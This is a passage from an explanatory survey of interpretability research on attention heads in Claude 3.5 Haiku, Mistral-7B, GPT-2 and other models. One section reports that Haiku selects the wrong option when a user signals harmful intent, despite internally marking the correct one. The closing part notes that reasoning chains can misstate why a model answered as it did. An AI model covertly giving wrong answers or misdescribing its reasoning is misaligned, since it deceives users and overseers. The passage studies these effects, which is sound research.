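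Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from features at the first "Sally" directly to the output "Sally". So the graph shows only that Haiku predicted "Sally" because the word had already appeared, and it omits the fact that "Aunt" came before it. Earlier work on induction heads had explained this step in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be seen as "a kind of regression". For many prompts, they found that the missing attention step made the graph "essentially useless". The same omission left some explanations in the companion study of Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), as untested guesses.

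### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. They started from the score that a head gives a pair of tokens before the softmax:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the reading token and at a token it could read, and W_QK is the head's QK circuit. We can ignore the division by √d_k because it rescales every score equally. The score is linear in each of the two vectors, so if we write both vectors as sums, the score becomes a sum too.

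To write the vectors as sums, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few features in a large dictionary. For the two tokens, this gives

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + e_k

where f_i is the direction of feature i, and a_i and c_j measure how active the features are at each token. The vector b is a bias, a constant that is the same at every token, and e_q and e_k are errors, the parts of the vectors that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Multiplying out gives

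score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms that contain b, e_q or e_k

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the reading token with one at the other token. The part in brackets is a fixed property of the head, while the activities a_i and c_j depend on the prompt. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it. A hundred active features at each token give 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort the terms by size and examine the largest. They call this QK attribution.

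One prompt from Kamath and colleagues shows how several pairs can contribute at once. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue", and some of its heads attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The table uses three kinds of interaction that the researchers found, but the numbers are invented. Each cell multiplies the two activities by the head's weight for that pair.

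| At the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" (activity 3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (activity 2) | "Any name" (activity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activity 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (activity 1) | 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score for "Sue" is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Both occurrences of "Mary" are also names of an aunt, so suppose they score 2 + 1 = 3 each and the other 13 words and punctuation marks score 0. After the softmax, "Sue" gets a weight of 0.88. If we delete the feature "token after Mary", the score of "Sue" falls to 3, and "Sue" and each "Mary" get a weight of 0.27. The head would still favour the aunt's names, but it would no longer favour "Sue", the name that comes next, over "Mary".

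In the actual model, Kamath and colleagues also found that mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. The head therefore applies at least two separate tests and adds their results. They warn that even this picture is greatly simplified, because many other pairs contribute.

### Finding the heads that carried an effect

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, so a researcher needs to know which heads are worth explaining. Kamath and colleagues divide each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it. For an edge from feature s at one token to feature t at another, one layer later, the share of head h is its head loading:

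loading_h = a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s) × A_h

A_h is the attention weight that the head gives to the token with feature s, and W_O W_V is its OV circuit. Suppose that a_s is 2 and a_t is 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV strength of 1.5 between the two features has a loading of 1.5. A head with a weight of 0.9 and an OV strength of 0.1 has a loading of 0.18. The loading corrects a heatmap much as multiplying by the value vector does, but for one specific effect.

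The formula requires the two features to be in adjacent layers. Across longer distances, information can also pass through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes through five layers if information can also bypass the heads in any layer. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing features at every layer of the residual stream, so that each edge spans only one layer. This loses the exact linear treatment of the feed-forward layers, and those parts of the graph may hold only for the particular prompt.

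### "Aunt Sally"

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the head loadings pointed to a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The QK attributions for these heads showed two overlapping preferences, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues then tested the preference for aunts and uncles by steering, which means turning a feature's activity up or down while the model runs. They reduced the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" only in the keys of the chosen heads, so the heads would still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Because the edit could affect these heads only by changing where they attend, the result is good evidence that the feature helps determine where they attend.

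The word "Sally" alone doesn't reveal that she is an aunt, so another group of heads attends from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and adds a feature at "Sally" for "the last token was Aunt". Most of these heads' attention score came from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title before a name" features at "Aunt".

This is the two-step structure that Olsson and colleagues described, but the matching in Haiku is less literal because the concepts of a title and a name contribute to the attention scores. So the same dark cell in a heatmap can come from a literal match in one model and a match of concepts in another, and we can distinguish them only by examining the query and key.

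### The opposite of "petit"

Given the French for "The opposite of 'petit' (small) is", Haiku writes "grand" (large). The March graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. The researchers guessed that some heads reverse the meaning of their input, but they couldn't confirm this or explain what determines when such heads do so.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find that a limited group of heads carries the change from small to large. These heads' attention scores depend partly on "opposite" features at the end of the prompt and partly on "adjective" features at the word they attend to. When the researchers turned down the "opposite" features in the queries, "grand" became much less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Turning down the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller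 effect.

A heatmap would show the end of the sentence attending to "petit", a pattern equally consistent with repeating the word and with giving its opposite. The steering results show that the request for an opposite controls whether these heads act. They provide less evidence about the reversal itself, which happens in the OV circuit.

### The year 1945

In the third prompt, the user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the March graph, this answer traces back to features at the letter B and the tokens after it, but the graph doesn't show how Haiku chose that option.

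Ameisen and colleagues found three features that become active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They suspected that the last token of the prompt attends to these features and picks up the letter stored beside them. QK attribution supported this. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mechanism. A query feature for "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" matches a key feature for "correct answer", and the OV circuit copies the option's letter. The query's bias also matches "correct answer", so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions. To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned the "correct answer" feature down on the tokens of option B and up on those of A or C, and they report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

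This explains how Haiku selects an option it has already marked as correct, but not how it recognises that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that the mark depends on features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error terms hid the links between these two sets of features, and the researchers could not trace this step any further.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the same kind of head on 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement before each question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, but the heads that select answers often attended to the wrong one.

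The cause was a negative interaction between key features for harmful phrases and a query feature for refusing and redirecting the user, which lowers the attention score on these heads. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Turning down the refusal feature in the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93%. Someone who saw only these heads' heatmaps could easily have concluded that Haiku took the wrong option to be true.

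The explanation is incomplete. Turning up the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but turning it down on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. The researchers have not explained how error terms interact with the refusal feature, and they present the work as preliminary.

### "The color of a banana is yellow?"

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues looked for features that recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, as one would expect the model to do, but found no clear evidence of them.

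Working back from "Yes" led to features for a correct answer and, before those, a feature for "plausible properties of things". Working back from "No" led to features for false statements and a feature for "discordant statements". Both routes led to features at the word "banana", but these were mostly general features about nouns. They did not explain why the model arrived at the "plausible" feature in one case and the "discordant" feature in the other.

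In the yellow version, a group of heads that the researchers call concordance heads carried the information from "banana". In the red version, another group, the discordance heads, carried it instead. The table shows how each pair of features, one at the colour word and one at "banana", changes the heads' scores, and what each group of heads writes at the colour word.

| Heads | "Yellow" with "banana" | "Red" with "banana" | What the heads write |
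|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score | "Plausible properties of things" |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score | "Discordant statements" |

In this account, the heads' query and key matrices contain the association between bananas and yellow. The comparison happens in the attention score, and the outcome depends on which group of heads attends to "banana". A heatmap averaged over both groups could look much the same for the true and false statements.

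The researchers tested this on the yellow prompt by changing only these heads' queries at the colour word, turning one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Even with moderate steering, Haiku's answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". In other experiments, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer.

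Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check one aspect of a statement, and that all the checks must succeed for the model to accept it, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. They compare this to a person who can tell that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without working out the product.

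The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". Features at "23" for numbers that are 5 apart raise the concordance heads' scores on "5" and lower them on "6", and they have the opposite effect on the discordance heads. Again the researchers found no clear sign that Haiku had first worked out the sum.

The eigenvalues of W_QK, which indicate whether a head favours tokens that resemble the query, provide further evidence that doesn't depend on features. They are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. So the claim that these heads respond to matches and mismatches is fairly well supported. The claim that Haiku doesn't compute the answer first is weaker, because it depends on not finding certain features, which the dictionary may have missed.

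### What feature pairs leave unexplained

QK attribution explains a head's attention scores, but its attention weights depend on the differences between those scores. In the "Mary Sue" example, adding 3 to every token's score would leave every weight unchanged. A large positive term for one token therefore explains nothing if the other tokens have the same term. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every token, including negative ones, but a person has to search the lists to find out why a head gave little attention to the others. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) partly addresses this when measuring how one component influences a later head. It takes the standard deviation of the component's contributions across all the tokens the head could attend to, so a contribution that is the same for every token counts as zero.

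The formula also doesn't account for position. It assumes that a token's residual stream vector contains all the information about the token, but rotary embeddings add position later, inside the head. If a text mentions several people with titles, each name should presumably attend to the nearest title, but Kamath and colleagues leave open how this happens.

The researchers also had to steer many heads at once, roughly 3–10% of Haiku's heads in the "Sally" experiment. This is probably because other heads take over when some stop attending, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

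All four main case studies use short prompts on one model, and the researchers chose the prompts by hand. They expect most of the heads to do other things on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues later found this for the head that selects answers. Anthropic's model is also closed, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on it. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has applied the idea to an open model, Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the graphs for this model replace the attention layers with simpler units that have their own features, and list the query and key features that make each unit attend where it does.

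### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

A dictionary of features takes a lot of computation to train and leaves errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without one. The researcher chooses a property that might guide a head, such as the category of a word, and collects queries along with two kinds of key. A matching key k⁺ shares the property with the query and a mismatched key k⁻ does not, while everything else stays the same on average. The method multiplies each query by each kind of key, averages the products and subtracts:

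ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

In a head with two dimensions, suppose the first entry of every query and key stands for category and the second for something else. Both entries are 1 or −1 at random. If the query is (z, s), the matching key is (z, s) and the mismatched key is (−z, s). The average products are

E[q k⁺ᵀ] = [1 0; 0 1] and E[q k⁻ᵀ] = [−1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Their difference is [2 0; 0 0], so only the category entry survives. In a real head, the property may lie along any combination of entries, and a standard matrix factorisation of ΔC recovers those directions and counts them.

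Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small heads they trained on a retrieval task with two known hidden variables. It recovered the right number of directions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the variables apart. When they swapped both variables between two keys, all the attention moved from one token to the other.

They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick items of a requested category out of a list. The method found a single direction for each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles. Swapping the part of the keys that lies in the span of these directions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. But some of the attention did not move, so the heads must also use other information.

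Another set of prompts listed nine objects in labelled boxes and ended with a question such as which box the jam was in. A head can find the box by the object's identity or by its order in the list. The method separated the two, finding that order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

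The researchers could also divide a head's scores into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder, which measures how much of a score the first two do not explain. In one example, the head's order part partly favoured a wrong box, which the softmax weights might have hidden. Contrastive covariance can only confirm and measure a pair that a researcher has already thought of, whereas QK attribution can turn up an unexpected one, such as "yellow" and "banana".

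### Extracting rules from a head

Both methods explain a head's choices on particular prompts or for a chosen property. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for general rules that predict what a head will output on any text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and used the same expansion into feature pairs to find what activates each output feature.

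In one simple rule, an output feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" when "if" appeared earlier. To find such rules, the researchers took up to 100 key features that promote an output feature, paired each with the 100 query features that attend to it most strongly, and ranked the resulting pairs, up to 10,000 in all. For most output features, around 100 rules were enough to predict well when the feature would be active, though the predictions were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most with 100 random texts that did not activate it.

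Friedman and colleagues also found rules that depend on something being absent from the text. These rules capture competition between tokens, which researchers using QK attribution have to inspect manually. One feature activates on the "com" of a web address because the head attends to the "://" before it. If the word "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens. The examples that activate the feature would suggest that it stands for web addresses, without revealing this exception. Depending on the layer, 5–25% of the texts that fit a simple rule also contained a distracting feature of this kind. Adding a distracting word to the start of a text weakened the output feature, and adding more copies weakened it further.

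A few features depend on counts. One in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, so no single dark cell in the heatmap explains its activity.

These rules assume that the feature that attracts a head's attention is also the one it copies. The QK and OV circuits are separate, so the two features can often differ. A head could attend to the previous token because of its position but copy the information that the token is an adjective. A rule with one feature per token would include only one of these features.

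## Whether a head has a single job

Friedman and colleagues looked for rules that hold on any text, but most of the names researchers give heads come from a single task. "Name mover" and "answer-selection head" describe what a head did on prompts written to bring out that behaviour. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the practice of picking a task, finding the heads that matter for it by ablation or circuit tracing, and naming them after the task. This produces a list of separate types that doesn't show how heads relate to one another or allow for a head that does several things.

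If a head that selects answers in a quiz does something else in a novel, the dark cells in its heatmap for the novel need a different interpretation.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for studying what a head does across a large sample of ordinary text. It ranks heads by simple measures and displays the texts where a head attends most strongly. For any link between two tokens, it lists the feature pairs that raised the attention score (QK attribution) and the pairs that connect what the head read to what it wrote. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

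Luger and colleagues examined four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of them continues repeated text, as an ordinary induction head does, but it also responds to rhyme. In one poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, which makes the model more likely to end the line. The matching is looser than in literal induction, but the copying is the same.

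Other heads of this kind match opposites or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The usual induction score counts only exact repeats of a token, so it misses these matches. The name "induction head" still fits these heads if it covers matches between features as well as between tokens.

Earlier researchers named another head for its part in measuring the width of a line of text, but on ordinary text it does three unrelated things.

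| Behaviour | Example | Reads from → to |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776" | "776" → "1" |
| Split words | The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into two pieces | "ability" → "interpret" |
| Line breaks | The end of a line | Line break → an earlier line break |

Luger and colleagues checked whether these are also separate behaviours inside the head. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the strongest links and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. All three sets formed distinct clusters that matched the three behaviours. The method can mislead, because high-variation directions need not affect the attention score. A stronger test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original, but nobody had done this.

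A head can handle unrelated jobs better than a neuron can. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. A head can write in many directions, so it can put the results of each job in a different part of the residual stream, where later layers can distinguish them.

A method can also identify a head's behaviour without showing its limits. The feature pairs for years suggested that the head links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the heatmaps nor the feature pairs had shown this cutoff.

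The answer-selection head from the multiple-choice experiments on Haiku does more than its name suggests. None of the texts where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. In the examples the researchers examined, which included code for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied information stored there.

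The features involved differed from case to case. For example, the query feature for multiple choice was never active at the same time as the key feature for sentiment. But when the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix, the features closest to it were others that mark content as relevant. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, and the key matrix brings them together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job. They looked at only a handful of examples, though, and they don't have a description of that job precise enough to test on every text.

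### The odd one out

The last of the four heads mostly links places to one another, with some people and sports teams. Its heatmaps were confusing until the researchers wrote their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and placed them all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's query and key matrices produce this preference. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After these matrices have acted on the vectors, the similarity is −0.47, compared with about 0.01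 for a country and cities in other countries. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, which leaves the foreign city with the highest.

On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The heatmap doesn't show why. QK attribution showed that the top pair was a feature for Ivory Coast and a feature for Zambia, which was active at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and copied the information to "a". The later head was therefore matching Ivory Coast, the country that didn't belong in the passage, with Zambia.

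The researchers tested this reading by swapping the country. The attention to "a" was 0.87 for Ivory Coast, 0.08 for Zambia, and 0.10 for Zambia's capital, Lusaka. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight. Many other examples for this head had no odd one out, and some had nothing to do with places. The 98% result establishes a real mechanism, but that mechanism is only part of what the head does.

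The researchers picked these four heads by hand, so the sample cannot show how common each situation is. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) modified individual heads in translation models to attend to chosen words. Some heads improved accuracy whether they were made to attend to a particular word or to the one after it, but these heads were not widespread. Other heads handled the same relation between words in more than one translation direction.

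### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin tallied what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B do on the same passages from four novels used to measure how much of its attention goes to sinks. After setting the sinks aside, Oskin sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations, based on the position of the token a head reads relative to the current token.

| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention (%) |
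|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2 |
| The previous token | 8.1 |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1 |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4 |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7 |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4 |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4 |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5 |
| The token before that occurrence | 1.0 |
| The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5 |
| Numbers and formatting | 3.2 |
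| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1 |
| None of these (function words 65 or more tokens back) | 17.3 |

About half of this attention stays within 64 tokens, and induction, the best-studied behaviour, accounts for only 3.4%. Most heads are far from specialised, and the median head's most common operation takes 23% of its non-sink attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. Treating all the short-range operations as one family raises the number of nearly pure heads to 191, so some of the apparent variety comes from dividing nearby tokens into narrow bands.

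The categories describe the positions a head attends to, which are not the same as its job. A head that always links a verb to its object would look mixed here, because the object can be one word away or ten. Haiku's line-width head has three behaviours, but the census would count two of them as one, because its links within years and within split words both go to the previous token. The texts were all novels, which contain little code and few tables. The 23% figure is strong evidence that few heads have a fixed reading position, but weaker evidence that few have a single purpose.

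Some heads in the census have a recognisable role. Oskin chose the 16 heads whose attention to earlier occurrences of the current word best predicted the model's next token. Oskin then repeated the selection on each half of the novels and got 13 of the same heads, all in layers 15 to 22. A rule that found the occurrence these heads attended to and copied the word after it matched the model's predictions better than any copying rule that ignored attention. One rule that ignored attention picked the earlier occurrence with the longest run of matching words before it, and agreed with the heads only about half the time.

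### Splitting the parameters instead of the heads

A head may contain several behaviours, and one behaviour may extend over several heads. In either case, studying heads one at a time would be misleading. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a small language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads, into simple parts that can span several heads, instead of treating the head as the basic unit.

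Their method works in four steps.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of many very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Weaken the unimportant subcomponents by different amounts and check that the model's output barely changes. A subcomponent with importance 0 can be removed completely, partly or not at all, while one with importance 1 has to stay intact.
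4. Penalise solutions that need many subcomponents for one token or that use the same subcomponent on a large share of tokens.

In the third step, some combinations are random and others come from a search for the combination that does the most damage. The search guards against parts that cancel each other. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tried removing all the unimportant parts together could call both unimportant. Removing just one changes the logit by 5, which shows that the model uses both.

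The decomposition left about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. These subcomponents only approximate what the model uses. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together, without the remainder, had a loss of 2.72. Keeping only those marked as important raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. Longer searches also found damaging combinations that broke the reconstruction.

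### One query component across several heads

Several heads in layer 1, the second of four layers, attend to the previous token, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that they rely on the same part of the query matrix. One of these heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and a researcher using the usual approach would label it a previous-token head without looking further.

That query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of tokens, and a key subcomponent it interacts with matters at 99.8%. Because the two are almost always active, they can't pick out a particular kind of word. They can still score nearby tokens higher, because rotary embeddings rotate the key relative to the query by an angle that grows with distance. In a simplified head with two dimensions and a rotation of 30 degrees per token, a pair that scores 1 at distance zero would score 0.87 one token back, 0 three tokens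 back and −1 six tokens back. In several heads, the real pair likewise interacted strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents one at a time. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended there, while removing any other made no visible difference. The heads seem to carry forward different information from the previous token, since their OV circuits mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, though the researchers consider this evidence weak. Several heads may share one rule for where to attend so that the layer can copy more information than a single head could.

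The same query subcomponent also takes part in a second behaviour when it interacts with a different key subcomponent. The table shows the pairs the researchers studied in this layer.

| Query part is active at | Key part is active at | What the pair makes heads attend to | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every token | Almost every token | The most recent tokens | Most of the six |
| Almost every token | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Earlier boundaries in the text | Nearly all, at different distances |
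| "Is", "seems" and similar verbs | "It" | An earlier "it" | Mainly one, with some in another |
| "Is", "seems" and similar verbs | "There", "here" and "it" | An earlier "there", "here" or "it" | Mainly one, with some in another |

The previous-token head takes part in both of the first two behaviours, so its label covers only one of its jobs. The label is also incomplete because the behaviour continues in other heads. The pairs described as detecting "it" are less precise than that description suggests, and often make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

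Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example from a real large language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only across several. Previous-token attention isn't such an example, because one head displays it plainly by itself and the model is very small. But the ablation shows that a head can be the wrong unit for explaining why a model attends where it does.

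### Adding sparse attention after pretraining

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took models that had finished pretraining and trained them further to use as few links between tokens as possible. They put a switch on every link, which is open with a probability that depends on the match between query and key:

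weight used(i, j) = s_ij × softmax weight(i, j), where s_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise

The training minimises the expected number of open links while holding the model's loss close to a chosen target. The pressure to close links eases when the loss rises above the target and grows when it falls below. A closed link carries nothing, whereas a link with a small softmax weight still carries a little. Attention sinks also weakened, and in GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to about zero from layer 5 on.

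GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B, an openly released model, kept 0.44%. For GPT-2, that is at most about nine links per head in a text of 64 tokens. Loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo, raising perplexity by about 2% and 4% respectively. The extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single processor.

Draye and colleagues found much smaller circuits in a sparse version of GPT-2. When the model had to repeat a string of letters, accounting for 90% of the original model's preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original but only 9 in the sparse version. The sparse heads also had cleaner induction patterns. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", 5 heads in the sparse version carried most of the effect of "large" on the answer, compared with more than 40 in the original.

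However, the sparse model works differently from the original. For two standard tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training. The links inside the heads overlapped by 5–10%, slightly more than the 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the model to reorganise itself. A clear heatmap from the sparse GPT-2 therefore doesn't explain the GPT-2 that people already use. The sparse model's use of fewer heads per task also doesn't show that each head has only one job, because the same head could serve many tasks.

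### Models with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a more drastic change. They trained Transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron or entry in a head could then connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons or entries.

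Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early feed-forward layer marks the opening quote with two signals, one showing that it is a quote and one showing its type. A single attention head later uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so the final token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

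A head that spreads its attention evenly can perform the main step of a calculation, even though its heatmap looks uninformative. In another circuit, which decides how many square brackets to close, one head gives every token about the same weight and so averages a signal that is active at each opening bracket. The average represents the nesting depth. The researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because the average shrinks as the text grows. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

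Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also lists unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the main limitations. The models still don't fully separate one job from another. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were spread over several parts that also did other things. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

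### Values that people can read

Both of these methods simplify connections. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, instead changed what a head passes on. In an ordinary head, the numbers in a value vector have no fixed scale and mean little by themselves. Oskin put each of them through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

v = σ(W_V x)

Each entry can then be read as the degree to which some feature is present at a token. If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens, and the feature is fully present at the first and absent from the second, the head's output for that entry is 0.7. Two training penalties encourage entries to stay near 0 on most tokens and to avoid intermediate values. The output matrix remains unrestricted. When Oskin tied a head's output directly to the vocabulary, the head's values stopped responding to the text.

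The models had 125 million parameters. The table compares an ordinary model with three of the designs. An entry counts as readable if it varies with the text and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of the tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

| Design | Readable entries (%) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
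|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | – | 25.4 | 109.4 | 41.2 |
| Sigmoid in half the heads, both penalties | 57 | 25.7 | 112.5 | 38.8 |
| Sigmoid in every head, penalty for activity only | 44 | 21.4 | 189.6 | 38.3 |
| Sigmoid in every head, both penalties | 59 | 23.1 | 146.2 | 37.9 |

Oskin describes the attention designs as equal in quality to the ordinary model, except for a clear loss when every head has a sigmoid and only one penalty. But all 15 designs scored below the ordinary model on ARC-Easy. Because Oskin trained each model only once, a lucky run of the ordinary model could explain this. After a second pass through the training data, the ordinary model also scored higher on LAMBADA (27.5%) than two versions that combined readable attention with readable feed-forward layers (26.4% and 26.2%). The loss in quality is probably small at this size, and nobody has measured it in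 large models.

About half of the readable entries that Oskin inspected had a clear meaning. One responded to words such as "everyone", "users" and "politicians", and another to "body", "mind" and "love". Each head in this model has 64 value entries that act as detectors with separate meanings, so the design doesn't give the head a single job. The sigmoid makes it easier to see what a head copies but not why it attends to a particular token, because the queries and keys work as before.

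## Attention between the steps of a written chain of reasoning

Readable values and sparse links help explain how a model computes a single token. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write a chain of reasoning before they answer, often thousands of tokens long, and every token becomes input for the ones that follow. Because later steps draw on earlier ones through attention, an attention heatmap of the whole chain looks like a record of which steps mattered.

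Saying that a step mattered can mean that the model attended to it, that the answer depended on it, or that it states the true reason for the answer. These claims need different evidence, because a model can attend to a step without using it, and its answer can depend on a step that misdescribes how the model reached that answer.

### Three ways to score a sentence

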